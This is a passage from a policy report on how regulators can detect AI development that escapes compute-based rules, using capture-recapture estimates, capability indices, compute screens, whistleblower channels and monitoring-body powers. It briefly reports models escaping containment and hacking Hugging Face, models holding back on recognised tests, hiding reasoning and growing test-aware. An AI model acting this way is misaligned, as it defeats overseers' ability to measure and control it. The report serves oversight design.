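Comparing two lists shows which models are missing from one of them. It can also estimate how many are missing from both, using the same method as for fraudulent accounts. Suppose developers have reported 40 models and an independent catalogue contains 50 models that should have been reported, with 25 models on both lists.

The catalogue's 50 models include 25 of the 40 that developers reported, or 62.5%. If the catalogue includes the same share of all the models that should have been reported, the total is 50 ÷ 0.625 = 80, and developers have reported half of them. The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different models, so about 15 are on neither.

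Because the lists are short, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 67 to 92 models, so anywhere from 2 to 27 could be on neither list. An authority should publish the range along with the central figure.

As with the fraudulent accounts, linked lists make the estimate too low. Suppose the people who compiled the catalogue copied 10 of the 25 shared models from published reports. They then found 40 models on their own, 15 of which had reports. Those 15 are 37.5% of the 40 reported models, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.375, or about 107, and the estimated number on neither list rises from 15 to 42.

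Lists can be linked without any copying, because a well-known company's models are more likely to be in both. The authority can reduce this error by calculating each group separately:

| Group | Reports | Catalogue | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known developers | 20 | 20 | 17 | 24 |
| Other developers | 20 | 30 | 8 | 75 |
| Sum | 40 | 50 | 25 | 99 |

The lists are the same as before, but the estimate is 99 models instead of 80. Most of the unreported models belong to the less familiar developers, so the authority also knows where to look.

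Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If 10 models in the catalogue did not have to be reported, the estimate falls to 40 ÷ 0.625 = 64 once they are removed, so an authority should remove such models before estimating. If the authority failed to match five models because the two lists used different names for them, it would count an overlap of 20 and estimate a total of 100.

Public catalogues are a poor check on internal models. An unreleased model that its developer hasn't reported has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate will leave out most of them. An estimate of unreported incidents would also be too low. The OECD's public catalogue of AI incidents, which includes *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), could serve as a second list beside the AI Office's reports. But many incidents become public only when a company discloses them,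 and a company that tells the public has probably told the regulator too.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

People inside a company can report what neither list contains. The AI Office has launched a secure tool for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also opened a complaints tool for the public and a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. Downstream providers can use their channel to complain about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

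Each group can notice different reporting failures. Downstream providers receive technical documentation, so they can tell when it is incomplete or wrong, but they know little about models that aren't on sale. The public mostly notices harm from released products. Of the three groups, only staff are likely to know about internal models, and they are also the best source of evidence on concealment. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly, so someone inside could have told the AI Office earlier.

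The channels for employee tips are only about four months old, too new to judge by results. Employees may also stay silent because people on a small team can easily guess who spoke. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team may not qualify. A lack of tips is therefore very weak evidence that a company is reporting properly.

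Tips can also be wrong. An employee may see one project and misunderstand the rest, and a downstream company may compete with the provider it complains about. An authority should use a tip to decide which document to ask for, and then judge the document. A tip that names a model, a date or a missing report is much easier to check than a general warning about a company's safety culture.

The EU has another channel that doesn't depend on anyone inside the company. Its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission an alert about a model if a simple majority agrees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead to an information request as well as a designation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Its members mostly work in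 universities, so they will probably be better at spotting a surprising model after its release than one that has never left the company.

All these channels need staff to follow up. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Those teams also have to read the answers from more than 30 companies, so many vague complaints could delay the checks that would find a missing report.

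## Testing capability when compute no longer shows it

Anyone who can use an unreported model can test it, even if it appears in no public catalogue and its developer used a technique that nobody thought to list. A monitor can therefore look for models that score much higher than their declared compute would predict, without first knowing how the developers achieved those scores. This requires a measure of capability that stays comparable across many models and several years, such as the ones Epoch AI and METR publish.

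### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests wear out quickly. Models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score for each model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, it uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale as the models' capability:

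expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should get half the questions right, a model at 160 about 73%, and a model at 140 about 27%. Epoch AI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, so a model can have an index score without taking every test.

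The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 20 points above the best score a year earlier.

Some scores are much less certain than others. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145, with a range of 139.5 to 152.5, which covers more than ten months of progress at 15 points a year. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which also uses internal tests. The two versions give similar scores for the older models they share. OpenAI's o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index and 149 on Anthropic's, and GPT-4.5 scores 137 on both.

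### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

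The leading model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The choice of tasks affects the result. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimate rose to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Progress may have sped up, but comparing the two figures mixes any change in AI with the change in the test.

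Time horizons are also a poor guide to work that has no checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of a few hours at most, against METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its tasks came from daily work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data like this to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He may well be right that the horizons are too high, but a monitor mostly needs to know which models are unusually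 strong for their compute, and a test that overstates every model's ability can still be good enough for that.

Test questions sometimes end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. An authority can write new questions of similar difficulty and keep them private. If one model's score drops much more on the new questions than its competitors' scores do, that model was probably trained on the old ones.

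A developer or a model can also lower a score on purpose. The developer might give the model little time to think, or the model might recognise a test and hold back. Evaluators can look for signs of holding back in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Kaplan warns that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to.

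Public scores also leave out unreleased models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had three that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithms and staff numbers. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

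Anthropic could refuse requests and redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would show other companies how to go faster.

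Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

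There are reasons to prefer a lower number. METR gets 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from a much bigger training run. Epoch AI's public scores suggest something similar, since 20 points in the last year is about a third faster than 15. But the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which readers can't check because Anthropic left only the test scores in the public version.

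METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

A regulator who tracked only compute would therefore have seen steady growth while capability grew about twice as fast. The extra growth is ordinary technical progress that a compute rule doesn't measure, not evidence of evasion. Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR was not checking whether Anthropic had declared its compute correctly.

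Anthropic's public statements were not very informative either. The company has promised stronger security and monitoring once its research makes two years of progress in one year. In August it said the speed-up was below a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has passed the threshold. A regulator should ask for the estimate and its range, because "less than two" could mean 1.97 or 1.1.

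### A simple screen

A monitor can compare capability with compute by fitting a line to models whose compute it trusts. The inputs are each model's index score, release date and declared compute. Suppose the fit gives:

expected score = 160 + 10 × years since 1 January 2026 + 7 × log10(compute ÷ 10^26)

These numbers are invented, but they match the earlier pace. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which adds 7 × log10(5), or about 5 points. The passing of time adds another 10, for a total of 15. If the models typically fall within 3 points of the line, the monitor could query any model more than 6 points above it.

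| Model | Released | Declared compute | Expected score | Actual score | Gap | Query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 April | 2 × 10^26 | 164.6 | 166 | +1.4 | No |
| B | 1 July | 9 × 10^25 | 164.7 | 172 | +7.3 | Yes |
| C | 1 October | 1 × 10^25 | 160.5 | 164 | +3.5 | No |
| D | 1 October | 3 × 10^24 | 156.8 | 169 | +12.2 | Yes |

Model D scores as well as the line predicts for a model with about 55 times its compute, or for one released 15 months later. That is a good reason to ask its developer whether the model learned from a larger one or had a great deal of reasoning training. The authority doesn't need to guess the technique beforehand.

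The screen is bad at detecting small understatements of compute. If model B had really used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer had declared 9 × 10^25 to stay under California's threshold, the false figure would account for only 1.6 points of the gap. A declaration would have to be about seven times too low to produce a 6-point gap on its own. Invoices and chip records are better evidence of smaller understatements. An honest error of 30% moves the expected score by less than a point, so rough declarations are good enough for this test.

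The monitor should fit the line to models from before the rule, or to models whose records it has checked. If it includes the substitutes, they will pull the line up and look normal. But an old line goes out of date. If a developer's pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year while compute still supplied 5, everything else would supply 25 instead of 10, and its honest models would pass the 6-point mark within about five months. The monitor should probably keep the old line, fit a new one every few months, and look first at models far above both.

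A single trend line fitted to non-reasoning models would flag nearly every reasoning model. Epoch AI found that separate trends for the two types fitted its main measures best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and growth two to three times as fast. For example, its compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are almost the same, but its index gives Grok 3 a score of 139 and Grok 4 a score of 147. Both models are far above every threshold, so xAI had nothing to gain from hiding compute, and Grok 4's reasoning training is the more likely cause of the difference.

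### Innocent explanations for a high score

Better algorithms are the most obvious legitimate way to save compute, and Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the savings can be large. A company can also save compute without breaking rules by following the leaders. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. Followers reuse methods that others have already proved, and may train on the same practice tasks with less compute. Some drafting does break rules, as with the fraudulent Claude accounts, so the monitor has to check whether it did.

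An unusual score may come from the test rather than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* points out that a score also depends on the settings, the surrounding software and the grading. For instance, Epoch AI's table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thinking budget of 59,000 tokens and the larger Opus 4.5 only 32,000. Before contacting anyone, a monitor should retest a flagged model with some private questions and the same settings as the models it is compared with.

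The developer may also have followed the counting rules exactly. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total, so a distilled model can score well above the line even if its developer declared its compute correctly. Other models will score above the line by chance. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about one honest model in 44 will be more than 6 points above the line, so a monitor that screens 40 models should expect about one false alarm.

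A regulator can settle most of this by asking the developer for an itemised compute total, the names of any teacher models and the sources of generated data. A developer with a better algorithm may not want to describe it, but it can still provide its compute bills.

### Kaplan's proposals for measuring capability

Kaplan made his proposals in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested common limits based partly on pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could game such a limit, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures.

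Kaplan would combine several measures, according to IT之家:

- scores on tests taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor

The index would capture gains from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. The tests of evasion matter because ordinary safety scores are getting harder to interpret. Anthropic's automated misalignment score appeared to improve, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautions that the models have also become more aware of being tested.

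Companies already collect some of the data on AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and has some part in over 90% of it. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish such indicators. An authority would need to set the definitions first, since a company could change its reported share considerably by deciding what counts as "leading" a task.

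### What would replace activity under a speed limit

A speed limit would restrict how fast capability grows, or how soon one generation of models can help build the next. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build another. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

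A limit on the growth of an index score would be hard to enforce over short periods. Suppose the limit were 10 points a year and a developer continued at 15. After six months the developer would be only 2.5 points over. GPT-5.2's score of 152 has an uncertainty range of 149 to 157, so an excess that small would be within the uncertainty. Even after a year the developer would be only 5 points over.

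Developers would also have new ways to make progress outside the limit:

| Substitute | Trace | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out tests, or running them with little effort | Missing scores for tests the developer used to publish; higher scores when outsiders rerun them | Developer, evaluators |
| Keeping the strongest model in-house | Rising internal spending on AI agents; research results credited to an unnamed model | Developer |
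| Improving skills that the index doesn't test | Achievements in real work that the scores wouldn't predict | Users, researchers, evaluators |
| Saving up better methods during a pause | Heavy use of compute for experiments; a large jump when the pause ends | Developer, cloud companies |
| Relabelling capability research as safety work | A sudden rise in the safety share of compute | Developer |

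Internal spending could be a particularly good trace because companies already record it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September. A rise like that shows heavier use but not necessarily a stronger model, so the authority would have to compare it with the test scores of the models staff were using.

AI may already be improving without any limit at skills the tests don't cover. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A limit based only on those scores would miss some of the most striking progress of 2026. The authority could change the tests every year, but a new set of tasks can change the measured pace, as METR's did, so it would have to run both the old and new tests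 on the same models for a while.

Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time during a limit on pre-training to find better ways to train. The jump in capability would then come later, and perhaps be larger. A monitor that stopped measuring when the pause ended would record the pause as a success.

Capability research could be relabelled as exempt work under the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Anthropic said 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July, which gives a rough baseline. If the share jumped to 30% during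 each 14-day wait and then fell back, someone should look at the projects behind the increase, though they might be real safety work, since the exemption is meant to encourage it.

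## Giving a monitoring body the powers and data it needs

Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for information, and a developer whose model scores suspiciously high can decline to show its compute bills. A monitoring body with legal powers depends less on developers' goodwill. Legislators setting one up must decide whom it may question, what it may demand, how it exchanges data with other authorities, what it publishes, who funds it and how often it reports.

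### Whom the body may question

A law can let the monitoring body question only the firms that the main rule covers, or firms outside the rule as well. This choice matters more than any of the others for finding substitutes. Covered firms can explain why regulated activity fell, but the activity that replaced it often takes place at firms with no duty to report. An authority that can question only covered firms can measure how much regulated activity fell, but has to guess how much of it was replaced elsewhere.

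The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rented Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, shows how serious it can be when a monitoring body lacks a power it needs. US law generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. Nvidia had to follow the export rules and could count the chips it had sold, but Megaspeed held the records of who was using them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts sales to them.

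A US agency can't easily force a company in Singapore to answer questions, but it can make answering a condition of buying more chips. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia then has a strong reason to reply. The November rule on remote access takes roughly this approach by requiring exporters to collect the data centre's checks on its customers.

A second case is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems, and would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that their operators offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in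 began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not cover the incident that prompted it. Hugging Face, which detected the break-in, would almost certainly be too small to be covered. If the department could question only covered companies about covered incidents, it could not have asked either company what happened.

The EU has a somewhat wider reach. Its AI Office can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, even if the model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It can't use this power on cloud companies, chip sellers or resellers. When the Commission asked app stores and a search engine about nudification apps in December, it had to use the Digital Services Act.

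Legislators can also define which firms are covered so that coverage is harder to escape. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, the higher tiers of duties depend on what a developer spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. This includes affiliates' spending, so a developer can't avoid a higher tier by dividing its budget among subsidiaries (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The basic test still requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

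A law could require large developers to report regularly, and everyone else who trains, hosts, rents out or resells advanced AI to answer only when asked. To prevent unlimited searches of companies' affairs, the law could require the monitoring body to name the suspected substitute in each request, explain why the firm is likely to hold relevant records, and allow an appeal.

### What it may demand

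The EU AI Office has the most complete set of legal powers now in force. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three that it can use in sequence:

- **Documents and information (Article 91).** The office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or the Scientific Panel sends an alert about systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider has to give access, which can include source code.
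- **Measures (Article 93).** The office can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before using the second or third power, the office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for those refusals.

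Documents will usually be enough to measure substitutes. The most useful are itemised compute totals, cloud invoices, a list of models in internal use, and the names of any teacher models. A monitor would need to test a model when its scores don't fit its documents. It would rarely need source code, and asking for it would meet the most resistance.

Legislators can easily forget that the body also needs the power to make firms keep records. Cloud companies delete usage logs, so an authority that first requests data two years after a rule takes effect may find that nobody can supply the baseline. Requiring firms to keep a few totals for five years would cost them very little.

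A monitoring body needs enough staff to use its powers, and in July 2026 the AI Office had 72 people on its compliance and safety teams. Running a study like METR's at Anthropic at each of the ten or so companies that received the August safety questions would occupy about 25 of them for eleven weeks, and each study would answer only one question about one company. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, but the 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed would bring the two teams to only 110.

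The office has outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from its Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to an August announcement by the European Commission. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice can expect fewer questions than those that didn't. This saves staff time, but extending it to substitutes would be a mistake, because signing a code is no evidence about activity that the code doesn't cover.

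### Sharing data with other authorities

Other public bodies already hold much of what a monitor needs.

| Authority | Records it may hold | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Imports of chips and servers | Whether a buyer has received more chips than it declares |
| Energy regulator or grid operator | Connections and power use | Whether a site could run the chips its owner claims to have there |
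| Tax office | Research spending, equipment and payments between related companies | Whether a developer's spending fits the compute it declares |
| Competition authority | Ownership, mergers and large cloud contracts | Whether two apparently separate customers have the same owner |

Tax records could be especially useful for checking compute declarations. A developer near a threshold benefits from declaring little compute, but it benefits from reporting high spending if it claims tax relief for research. As in Fisman and Wei's comparison of trade records, the monitor would look for unusually large gaps between declared compute and reported spending.

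Tax law usually restricts access to returns tightly, but the monitor doesn't need to see them. It could send the tax office a list of companies and their declared spending, and the tax office could reply with the names of those whose returns differ by more than, say, half. The monitor would then question those companies directly.

Rules should be stricter for data the monitor shares with other agencies than for data it receives from them. If a company's answers about compute can go straight to tax inspectors or prosecutors, its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. A reasonable rule would let the monitor pass on evidence of a serious offence but bar other agencies from using routine answers for unrelated investigations.

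Even a single AI law can divide records between authorities. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). In the EU, the AI Office oversees an app if the company that made it also made the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities oversee most other apps. If users move from one kind of app to the other, neither authority's records will show the whole movement.

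### Publication, funding and timing

The body should publish its estimate of each substitute, the range around it, the method, and the records it could not get. It could also publish how many questions it sent and how many firms answered, without naming the firms. A fixed publication date matters because people can then notice a missed report. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the security of AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre had no fixed publication date that would have prompted the question earlier.

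The same centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April, dismissed them within days, and lost the replacement a few months later. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft bill would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

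Fees are the main alternative to a public budget. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies much as the US licenses national banks, with a new authority funded by the fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees would protect the authority from yearly budget fights. But if only licensed companies pay, its income falls when activity moves outside the licence, which is when a monitor has more to do. A public budget, or a levy on a broader base such as large cloud contracts, would avoid that problem.

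A yearly report is too slow for AI, because METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year. Quarterly figures would keep up better, and California already asks its largest developers for quarterly summaries. With so few companies, though, figures from a single quarter can be misleading. The body could publish a short set of figures every three months and a full analysis once a year, with corrections to the earlier figures.

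### The present designs compared

| Design | Whom it covers | What a monitor can obtain | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, access to models, corrective measures | Binding, with fines |
| California | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published frameworks, incident reports, confidential summaries of internal risks | Binding |
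| New York | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Similar filings, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Binding from the start of 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing directly, because auditors report to each company's board | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that invite them | Whatever the company agrees to show | Voluntary |
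| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Tests by government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Tests by independent organisations before the government approves a release | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by spending | Incident reports and independent audits | Bill under revision |

The state laws give a monitor a steady supply of documents, but only about the companies that file. Illinois will be the first state to add independent audits, which could catch false or incomplete filings. An auditor of a covered developer would still have little reason to look at a smaller company that is distilling the developer's model.

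President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

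The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company has its own auditor, so auditors may define a compute total or a dangerous capability differently. The results go to each company's board, so no public body can combine them. A common reporting form, with a copy sent to the Commerce Department, would be an easy improvement. Even then, the accord would cover only six companies, and a developer that wanted fewer checks could choose not to sign.

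Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic committed immediately and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. METR's study is the best available comparison for what access has meant in practice.

| | Amodei's proposal | METR's study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
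|---|---|---|
| Form of access | Continuing, with offices, badges and company laptops | One study of about eleven weeks, with interviews and internal data |
| Unreleased models | A view of internal systems and training | Test scores, but not the models, which METR did not request |
| Reporting | Incidents in real time | Published conclusions, with most of the strongest evidence redacted |

The comparison is a little unfair, because METR started a month before Amodei published the proposal. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make firm, public commitments. To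 judge an arrangement, an authority should ask for the contract and check what evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and whether the company can end their access early.

Embedded evaluators are probably the best way to learn about internal models and changes in how a company uses its compute, but they can't see what happens at a competitor, a reseller or a foreign cluster.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close much of the gap in oversight of internal models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company might keep its strongest model in-house instead.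 The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but Lau and colleagues report that its revision would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

All three focus on developers of advanced models. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect for 18 months, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow 32-fold, so the government should start collecting baseline data as soon as a bill passes. A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the testing centre to track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. This bill is closer to a monitoring mandate, but it covers only one trend.

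### The Financial Stability Board's yearly count

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis. They made banks hold more capital and easier-to-sell assets, which created an incentive for lending to move to non-bank firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, now measures finance outside banks every year. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) is the fifteenth in the series and covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90% of the world's economic output.

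The FSB starts by counting the assets of all financial institutions except central banks, banks and public institutions, mostly using national accounts that governments already compile. At the end of 2024 these assets came to $256.8 trillion, or 51% of the world's financial assets. They had grown 9.4% in a year, twice as fast as banks' assets. Most of them, such as those of pension funds and insurers, carry little bank-like risk.

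National authorities then identify firms whose activities could create bank-like risks, such as making multi-year loans with money that investors can withdraw the next day, or could undermine the post-crisis reforms by moving outside them. They classify firms by what they do, not by their legal form, so new kinds of company that do the same things are still included. The FSB calls the result the narrow measure.

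| Economic function | Typical firms | Assets at end of 2024 | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that investors could rush to leave | Money market funds, bond funds | $58.1 trillion | 15.1% |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance and leasing companies | $6.1 trillion | 5.5% |
| Market trading that depends on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | $4.9 trillion | 5.8% |
| Helping others to lend | Credit insurers, guarantors | $0.1 trillion | 2.5% |
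| Turning loans into securities | Securitisation vehicles | $5.3 trillion | 4.3% |
| Not allocated | Other financial firms | $1.7 trillion | 4.5% |
| Total | | $76.3 trillion | 12.7% |

Authorities classify firms as if no safeguards existed. The narrow measure may therefore overstate the danger, as the FSB acknowledges, but a firm can't get itself excluded by promising that it manages its risks well. The last row of functions is also useful because it shows the part the FSB could not classify, much like the open category on a list of AI substitutes.

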